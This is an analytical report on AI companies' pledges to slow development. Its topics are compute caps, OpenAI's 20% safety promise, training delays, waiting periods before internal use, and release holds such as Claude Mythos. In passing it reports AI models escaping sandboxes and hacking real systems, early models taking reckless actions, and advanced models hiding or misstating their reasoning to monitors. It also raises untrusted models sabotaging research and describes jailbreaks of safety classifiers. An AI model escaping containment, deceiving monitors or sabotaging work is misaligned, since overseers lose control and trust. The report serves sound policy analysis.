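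Gan then supposes that customers may lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company raises safety research to a constant 14.8% of its compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the company does most of the safety research early, starting with more than a third of its compute and returning to 5% once capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early helps more because it reduces all the danger still to come. Gan repeats the calculation from 25% for readers who think 75% is far too high, and the risk falls to 14%.

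In both calculations, capability research keeps its full 50% and every model arrives on its original date. The whole reduction comes from doing more safety research and doing it earlier. Letting the company also cut capability research lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point. This is a problem for supporters of caps, and Larsen and Dean's example company moves compute in the opposite direction, towards customers.

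Two of Gan's other results support caps more. When capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, regardless of what customers can use. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%, but Gan concludes that on these accounts Anthropic should slow capability research before it rations customers further. Caps also become more useful when society accepts a bigger sacrifice. If society accepts customers losing 69% of their services, the best plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30% risk, while one that also cuts capability research leaves 21%.

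None of these percentages measures the real danger. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which also judged that more caution could reduce it to 40%. Gan reads that judgement as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research must be. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so its results are not evidence that it does. It also assumes that the danger ends once the strongest AI model exists. If the danger continues, a constant plan with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

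The model also leaves out rivals' responses and the company's temptation to cheat. If it included them, a minimum for safety compute, taken from the compute that serves customers, might be more credible than a cap. The company would lose revenue but not its place in the race, so it would have less reason to break its promise if a rival caught up.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The main precedent for a compute pledge is a minimum for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

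The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded. On a generous reading, the team could always use a fifth of the chips that OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's compute grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, that fixed amount would be 9% of the total after one year, 4% after two and less than 1% after four. On a less generous reading, OpenAI could provide the 20% over the course of the four years, with most of it coming near the end.

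The question was still unsettled when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later *Fortune* magazine reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI had never clearly explained how to calculate the 20%.

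That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to company-wide safety efforts, and presented this as its 2023 promise. The new wording was no longer limited to compute OpenAI had already secured, which could make the promise larger. But it covered anything the company calls safety, not just research on a specific problem, which makes the promise much easier to keep. For example, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, which could count toward the 20%. Monitoring may be well worth the compute, but it is not the research that the Superalignment team was meant to do.

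OpenAI appears to have broken the original promise and then quietly revised it. The promise had no yearly schedule, no outside auditor and no penalty, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it told a reporter.

### Where developers stood in December 2026

No leading developer appears to have capped its capability research by early December 2026. OpenAI came closest to the effect of a cap in August, when it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But a temporary shift of resources does not limit how the company may use its chips next year.

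AI companies have called for more in public than they have promised to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for limits on the most advanced models (Faridi 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*). Earlier, in September, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but according to Gan it sets aside no compute for safety research. The think tank IFP has proposed giving companies incentives to move resources out of automated AI research, but only after that research crosses a risk threshold. That would bring back the problem of deciding when a company has crossed the threshold.

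Anthropic has started to publish the kind of number that a cap would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic expects these figures to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, which is a forecast in the terms used earlier. Its accounting of compute is also still crude. Gan notes that Anthropic based its estimate that safety receives about 6% of its research compute on best-effort labels for a single week, and that the company told investors it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

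## Training delays and waiting periods before internal use

Promises about timing restrict when a company trains a new model, or when that model may start to help with research. A compute cap limits how much research a company does but not which AI models do it. A company that cut capability research to a fifth of its chips could still use all of those chips to run its newest and least understood model.

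A training delay postpones the start of a training run, usually pretraining, while other work goes on. elifland and romeo call a waiting period a lag. Under a lag, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model is at least a set number of months old, or is no more capable than the models the company had that many months ago. Under a freeze, the company may not use models above a set capability level for AI research, however old they are. Lifland and colleagues think a single country could adopt a permanent freeze only if that level were fairly high.

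### What each measure stops

Suppose a company plans to train Model B from 1 January to 31 March and to use it from 1 April to help build Model C. Until then, its researchers use Model A.

| Dates | Six-week training delay | 60-day waiting period | Freeze at Model A's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 11 February | B's training has not begun; experiments continue with A's help | B is in training; experiments continue | B is in training; experiments continue |
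| 12 February to 31 March | B is in training | B is in training | B is in training |
| 1 April to 12 May | B is still in training | The company can test and sell B, but builds C with A's help | The company can test and sell B, but builds C with A's help |
| 13 to 30 May | B helps to build C | The wait continues | The freeze continues |
| From 31 May | B helps to build C | B helps to build C | B may not help until someone raises the level |

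Researchers get Model B at similar times under the two measures, on 13 May after the training delay and on 31 May after the waiting period. During a training delay, Model B does not exist yet, so nobody can steal or test it. During a waiting period, the company can study the finished model but also has to guard it. A training delay therefore suits a company whose security is not ready, while a waiting period suits one that does not yet understand its new model. The experiments that lead to better training methods continue under all three measures.

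### What Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the company had not yet started pretraining it.

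Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, it keeps the model out of research meant to make later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency increase that substantially. A company has an obvious reason to accept a shorter wait when its rivals aren't bound by the same rule, but a 14-day experiment will not show much about how a company copes without its best model for three months.

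More than 100 technical staff also moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Smaller research projects continued. If 100 people did this work for only the six weeks of the delay, they would contribute between 11 and 12 person-years of work. If they stay in their new jobs, the move could matter more than the delay.

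Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary actions first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", so they are closer to goals than to commitments. The delay ends when the company is satisfied with its own progress, and an outsider would struggle to show that it ended too soon. But the delay was already under way when Anthropic announced it, so nobody had to trust a promise that it would begin. Johnson reports that Anthropic had also recently limited internal use of another frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

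### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project put the proposals into its model of AI progress, and Lifland published the results the day after Anthropic's announcement.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | It starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
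| Waiting period of 14 days | The company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain, since each is the middle of a wide range of results. He also calls the assumption about incremental improvements generous. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so if smaller upgrades fall outside it, the real delay will be shorter than two and four weeks.

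A wait can delay progress by more than its own length. Suppose each new model takes six months of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research. The table gives the month in which each model is ready.

| Model | No wait | Two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 14 | 2.75 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 15 | 3.4 |

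The first wait delays the company by only one month, because research continues at half the speed that the new model would have allowed. But every later model adds to the delay.

Waiting periods delay research much less if AI contributes little to it. If each model sped up the work by only 10%, the first two-month wait would set research back by less than six days. Lifland and colleagues consider this an attraction of waiting periods, which slow AI progress most when AI is improving itself fastest. People who doubt that AI will ever improve itself quickly can accept the rule because they expect it to cause little delay.

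Longer waits cause longer delays, though not quite in proportion. In the example, a half-month wait delays the fifth model by one month, while a two-month wait delays it by 3.4 months. Lifland estimates that each day of a 60 to 90 day wait delays the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 1.7 days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of at least seven months. Lifland and colleagues tentatively suggested a nine-month wait.

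### Software overhang and the value of six weeks

A delay to one training run sets the company back only once, and the company can recover part of the lost time. Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and these accumulate as the software overhang described earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, for a limit on training compute to lead to a burst of progress later, the limit has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it, and progress has to be able to return most of the way to where it would have been. Anthropic's delay meets the first condition as soon as the run begins, and it probably meets much of the second because research continues in the meantime.

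If training efficiency improves 3.5-fold each year, as estimated, six weeks of progress makes the same compute about 16% more effective. The January run could therefore match the model planned for November with about 13% less compute, or use all of the compute to produce a better model.

A rough formula gives the delay that remains. Let D be the length of the training delay, and g the factor by which the postponed model would speed up research. During the delay, researchers do D days of work towards the following model at the old speed. With the new model's help, that work would have taken only D/g days. The lasting loss is

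D × (1 − 1/g)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 42-day delay sets research back 21 days. If it speeds research up by 10%, the delay sets research back about four days. Lifland's figure of two to three days would fit a model that speeds up research by only 5% to 8% compared with the models already in use. The AI Futures Project's own model is much more detailed, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The formula also assumes that researchers can do all the groundwork for the next model without the postponed one. If important experiments need the postponed model, more of the 42 days will be lost for good.

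In the passage Lotz quotes, however, Amodei calls the same six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He adds that these companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

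Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, while Lifland compares it with the time until AI becomes dangerous. Both can be right, because customers might get the next model several weeks late even if AI research becomes fully automated only days later than it otherwise would. But if Anthropic's research quickly makes up the lost time, the company also gives up less of its lead than the length of the delay suggests. Investors showed no sign of alarm, and ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

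The better argument for the six weeks is that the company can improve its security before there is a new model to steal, a benefit that does not depend on how long the delay postpones dangerous AI. A single training delay looks like a weak way to slow the field, and it may also be badly timed. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause which ends before the most dangerous period may give developers no extra time during that period, or even leave them with less. felipecalerof prefers measures that developers can tighten or relax as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

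### Waiting periods or compute caps

In November 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argued for blocking internal use of new models rather than moving compute out of capability research. In response, elifland and romeo wrote their comparison, which slightly favours caps, though they thought they might well change their minds.

The two sides were discussing slightly different policies. Hubinger mostly had in mind a block that depends on a risk assessment, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date. Hubinger's version could hold back a dangerous model for longer and let a safe one through sooner, but only if the assessment is good, and Westover doubts that it would be. A fixed wait needs no assessment, so choosing between it and a cap depends mostly on how AI research works.

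*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that compute limits research, because better methods come from experiments that need it. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper calls this assumption contestable because it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own methods ever faster without more chips. A cap on compute takes away what researchers need most if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, very capable AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips, and keeping them out of the work would slow progress more than a cap would.

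A cap slows experiments immediately, while a waiting period has no effect until the company finishes another model, and then only to the extent that AI does the research. METR found that AI help probably explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that a waiting period would already have some effect. Lifland and colleagues project that, compared with their compute rules, a nine-month waiting period would allow faster progress while models are weaker and slower progress once they are stronger. This favours the waiting period, because stronger models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

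A waiting period also loses less of its effect than a percentage cap does as the company buys more chips. Its effect increases when new models arrive more quickly, as in the example above.

Waiting periods have another advantage if the new model might be untrustworthy. Under a cap, that model can do any of the remaining research, and could sabotage it or train its successor to share its goals. A waiting period delays that opportunity and gives testers time to look for problems, but a well-hidden flaw could go undetected and still be there when a 60-day wait ends.

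Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to gain a year of delay, several times what a 60 to 90 day wait would gain. This compares a strict cap with a fairly mild wait, so it does not show that caps are the better kind of measure.

elifland and romeo would combine the two for the cap's immediate slowdown and the wait's long-term benefits, but if one were much easier to achieve, they would push for that one. Combining them makes sense because a company under only one restriction can partly make up for it, either by running older models on more chips or by getting more from fewer chips with its newest model. It would not remove the need for outside checks, since Lifland points out that a company could evade even a waiting period by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors.

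### What counts as a new model

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and they often keep improving the model after release. A rule about new models has to specify which checkpoints and later updates trigger the waiting period. Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". If each version is compared only with the one before it, a company could improve its model a little each week and never have to wait.

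annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a way to prevent this. The rule compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Suppose the rule treats a gain of five points on some capability index as substantial, and a model that scored 100 has completed its wait. An update that scores 104 is exempt. The next update scores 108, only four points more than the one before, but it has to wait because it is eight points above 100. A developer that wrongly declares a model exempt would face a penalty.

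If a waiting period starts at an early checkpoint, it could end before training does, and testers would have spent it studying a much weaker model. Under annawang's rule, the developer gives an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that identifies its exact weights. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would initially be ten days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many AI agents work together or when a model works on a long task. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

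The rule lets a developer keep training a checkpoint during the checkpoint's waiting period. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would create an overhang. The drawback of allowing it is that a model may improve considerably during the wait, because much of the later training consists of attempting tasks and learning from the results. However, each improved version needs its own wait before it can help researchers.

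A waiting period must also specify which uses of the model it covers. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, because a company may want its best model for this work. Auditors would then have to decide whether a task was safety research or capability research, a problem that also makes compute caps hard to apply. Lifland and colleagues would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

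### A rival's public model

During a waiting period, a company's researchers might use a competitor's model. On the October index described earlier, OpenAI's best model was only one point behind Anthropic's. If Anthropic made its staff wait to use a model of about that strength but let them use OpenAI's, the wait would hardly slow them down.

This loophole is largest when a rival has just released something as good as the waiting model, and it matters less when that model is far ahead of anything on the market. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, uses a chart from METR's report to compare the models that most Anthropic staff could use with those the public could use. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. A wait would take away that advantage, and a rival's public model might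 not replace it.

A rule based on a model's age can close this gap by applying to every model, whoever trained it. A company may not know when a rival finished training a model, but it knows the release date and could count from that.

A waiting period that covers only internal use lets a company sell its new model immediately, so a rival could use it for AI research while the company's own researchers were still waiting. elifland and romeo distinguish this internal-only version from a "uniform" one that also delays outside use. The uniform version would delay rivals' access to the model, but also the public's.

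Brinton would instead let companies do internal research only with models they have released to the public. Outsiders could then see how capable those models were, although Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself. The rule would also give a company a strong reason to release its newest model quickly, because releasing it would end the restriction.

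## Release holds and staged release

When a company rushes its newest model to the public, careless and hostile users get it along with honest ones. Developers have therefore promised release holds and staged releases. In a release hold, the company withholds the model until it meets a condition, such as having filters that reliably block dangerous requests. In a staged release, it releases the model in steps and checks the results of each step before taking the next. The two often go together, because a company that holds a model back from the public may still give it to a few partners.

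### Four ways to stage a release

| What the company varies | Example | What a stage can reveal | What should trigger the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first | How people use and misuse the weaker versions | Little misuse, and tools that can recognise the model's output |
| User group | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to security teams only | Faults that appear in real work, and holes in other people's software | Repairs to the worst holes, and safeguards that work on less trusted users |
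| Features | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but kept its ability to read images from most users until September | Risks of one ability, such as identifying people in photographs | Tests and rules for that ability |
| Safeguards | Anthropic offers one model as Fable 5, with strict filters, and as Mythos 5, with fewer | How often the filters block harmless work, and how people get around them | Evidence that looser filters would let little of the danger through |

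A stage is useful only if a bad result could stop the next one, so the company should say beforehand what would count as a bad result. Seeing no misuse in an early stage is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe. If 1,000 people try a model and none of them misuses it, the true rate of misuse could still be 0.3%, because at that rate a group of 1,000 would contain no misusers about 5% of the time. Among ten million users, 0.3% is 30,000 people. The evidence is weaker still if the company chose the first 1,000 because it trusted them.

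### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs that often read as if a person had written them. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published a version with 124 million and withheld the larger ones because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

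OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, after holding the full model back for just under nine months. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

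OpenAI did learn something during the staged release of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase in size added much less credibility than the one before it, which was a reason to think that publishing the full model would not change much. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, though the company did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

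Many AI researchers objected to the hold. They could not check OpenAI's results without the code and training details, and some suspected the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Others pointed out that a determined group could build its own copy. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so, and that two graduate students at Brown University built a copy in August without a background in language modelling. The students published theirs, so the public had a full-size model more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

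By November other developers had released larger models too, so the last stage of OpenAI's plan no longer protected anyone. OpenAI finished the plan anyway to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, which was a reasonable aim.

OpenAI did what it said it would do, but it never specified what finding would have made it stop. The absence of visible misuse is consistent with the critics' view that the hold was unnecessary. The hold also did not slow OpenAI's research. In May 2020 the company announced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

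### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Outsiders learned of the model in March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a data leak, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, states that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. A footnote in the card states that Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to hold back the model.

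Anthropic gave the model to a limited group under terms that restricted it to security work. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. By June the model had reached about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

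The April announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, included a condition for ending the hold. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try the safeguards on a less dangerous model. Willison thought the security risks were credible and the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. Others regarded the hold as marketing, since a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention, but it would be expensive marketing because Anthropic gave up months of sales to the general public.

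On 9 June Anthropic judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and launched Claude Fable 5. Classifiers check each request and send those about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The partners got the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had paid outside hackers to attack the classifiers, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request). But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

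The hold had lasted 15 weeks from the first internal use, or nine from the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree that it had met its condition. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fortune adds that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before the launch. The planned sale gave Anthropic a strong reason to want to end the hold, though the timing does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

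Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Within days of the launch, the US government responded with export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days. Anthropic said the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming work more often than before.

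If a safeguard blocked 99% of attempts and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore also keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days so that it can find people who attack them over many requests. It can do this only because the models run on servers that it or its business partners control.

### The hold of late 2026

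By the end of November, Anthropic was holding models back again. In his 30 November essay, quoted by Johnson, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

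This hold is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining. In his statement, Amodei does not name the models, say when the hold began or will end, or give a score that the classifiers must reach. The public knew more about the Mythos hold, because Anthropic had named the model, described its abilities and said who could use it. In November, outsiders could see only that the models had not been released, and they had to take the company's word for the reason.

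Anthropic could make the condition much firmer without giving up much. For example, it could promise not to release the models until outside testers have spent a stated number of hours searching for a universal jailbreak without finding one. People outside the company could then confirm that it had met the condition, though meeting it would not guarantee that the models were safe.

### Safety reports that come late or not at all

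Both the developer running a staged release and the public judging it need information. Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card or model card. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish such reports for all significant new public models more powerful than the best at the time. The table lists some launches from the following years.

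| Model | Launch | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web and writes reports | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Never published |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | About six weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to partners | 7 April 2026 | None, but six weeks after wide internal use began |
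| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |

The companies that published late or not at all mostly justified this by how they classified their models. Google said the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, although anyone could use it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a report because it was not a frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 White House promise, which covered models more powerful than GPT-4, since OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as better than its predecessors. xAI had not joined that promise, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which include being open about risks.

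A three-week delay matters because people use a new model most eagerly in its first days, when they know least about it. A late report also cannot inform anyone's decision about whether the release should go ahead. The breaches were easy to notice because the launch and the report both have dates. The penalty was a few days of criticism, which was evidently not enough to make on-time publication routine in 2025.

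Mythos Preview raises the harder question of whether a report should come with a model's first release or its first use. For the first time, Anthropic published a system card for a model it was not selling to the public, but its staff had already been using versions of the model for 42 days.

### What a hold leaves free inside the company

A company can delay a model's public release much longer than its own internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, while the public waited 15 weeks. Even the 24-hour review was new, and Anthropic introduced it because it worried that the model might damage internal systems.

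The system card describes some of what went wrong in the meantime. Early internal versions sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task, and using the model revealed problems in Anthropic's safety processes. Anthropic also assessed whether the model was speeding up AI research and concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that it had not crossed the company's threshold. During this period, Anthropic was also developing the next generation of models for general release.

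A release hold mainly guards against misuse by outsiders and protects much less against a model with goals of its own. Anthropic argues in its August risk report that known misalignment, and misalignment that appears only in some situations, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use. A model used inside the company can work on the code, the security and the training of its successors. If Anthropic is right, a release hold does not restrict the more dangerous of the two uses.

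Holding a model back can also make the company's internal work harder to judge. Outside users find faults that the developer missed, as Amazon's researchers did in June, and they notice when a model is much better than the last. If a company stopped releasing its best models, the public, rivals and governments would see steady, modest improvement while the unreleased models doing its research pulled further ahead.

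Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that the leading companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some insiders wanted them to stop training new ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

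The sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these views are. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

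Recent events support the spokesperson. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped their testing environments during the summer and some hacked into real systems. A release hold would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they happened before the models were released.

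Under one proposal in the Axios report, companies would keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products built on them, for instance in science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits and could misuse the models less easily. But a few companies would have abilities that nobody else has, and the arrangement would not slow the development of even stronger models. It would make sense only with a limit on internal use, such as the waiting periods described above.

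### What a hold achieves

Release holds are much harder to break in secret than most other promises to slow down. Millions of people would notice if Anthropic put a held model on sale, whereas not everyone can check whether a company has kept to a compute cap. The chance of detection in the earlier condition is therefore close to 1, so the penalty for breaking the promise only has to match what the company would gain.

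Outsiders can check a release hold only if they know about the model. Anthropic could have abandoned the Mythos hold in early March without breaking a public promise, because it had not yet made one. Even when outsiders can see that a hold has ended, they cannot see whether it ended for a good reason.

Holds also give defenders time. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. The partners had nine weeks to work on such flaws before the public got a model of the same class, with filters. They had longer before a rival caught up. Constantin reports that in October, six months after the partners' access was announced, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. A hold by one company therefore gives defenders about as much time as its rivals need to build something similar. In that time, someone has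 to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

The head start was also uneven. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are large American companies with their own security teams. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but not if its weak point is a program that nobody in the project examined. Adding partners spreads the benefit, but it also means more people could misuse the model or let someone steal it.

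### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, repaired its safeguards and brought it back. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so any safeguard meant to work after publication has to be in the model itself.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company with a closed model can decide on its filters in the week of the launch, but Moonshot had to decide what to leave out before it trained the model.

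Much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it, so a developer that wants a good programming model can filter out only some of the material that teaches it. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material, much of which is available online. This filtering makes misuse harder for people who lack the skill or money to do that, but does little to stop a capable criminal group or a hostile state.

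A developer can add a last stage by offering the model through its own servers before it publishes the weights. If anyone finds a danger during this stage, the developer can still keep the weights private, so outside testing matters most then. The stage should be long enough for testers to try retraining the model on what the developer removed, because an attacker with the weights would do the same.

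## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Because slowing down alone gains so little time, several developers have made promises that depend on what their rivals do. Such a promise can reassure a company that it will not have to slow down alone. It can also give the company an excuse not to slow down, because in a field with many developers at least one is usually careless.

### Four kinds of promise

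A company that promises "I will slow if you do" keeps going until it has evidence that its rivals are slowing, and then matches them. One that promises "I will slow first and resume if you do not follow" slows before it knows how rivals will respond, and returns to its earlier pace if they don't slow too. "I may relax if you do not slow" suits a company that already restrains itself and wants to be free to loosen those restraints if a rival behaves recklessly. The most generous promise is "I will stop competing and help you", which commits a company to abandon its own project and work on a rival's.

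Companies seldom know exactly what their rivals are doing, so it matters a great deal what each promise requires while they are unsure.

| Promise | Example | What the company does while it is unsure about its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| I will slow if you do | Anthropic's pledge to match careful competitors | Carries on |
| I will slow first and resume if you do not follow | The limited pause that Geoffrey Irving defends | Stays slow until it decides that the others have not followed |
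| I may relax if you do not slow | OpenAI's clause of April 2025 | Keeps its safeguards |
| I will stop competing and help you | OpenAI's Charter of 2018 | Keeps competing |

### The clauses that companies have written

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. It was worried that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. So it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

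If a trailing company would really join the leader, the leader would have room to be careful in the final stages of development. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI. The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when AGI seemed far away. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, those companies now believe they could be close to automating AI research. The two-year trigger might therefore apply to several companies at once, including OpenAI, and the Charter has no rule for a tie. OpenAI does not appear to have applied the clause to any rival.

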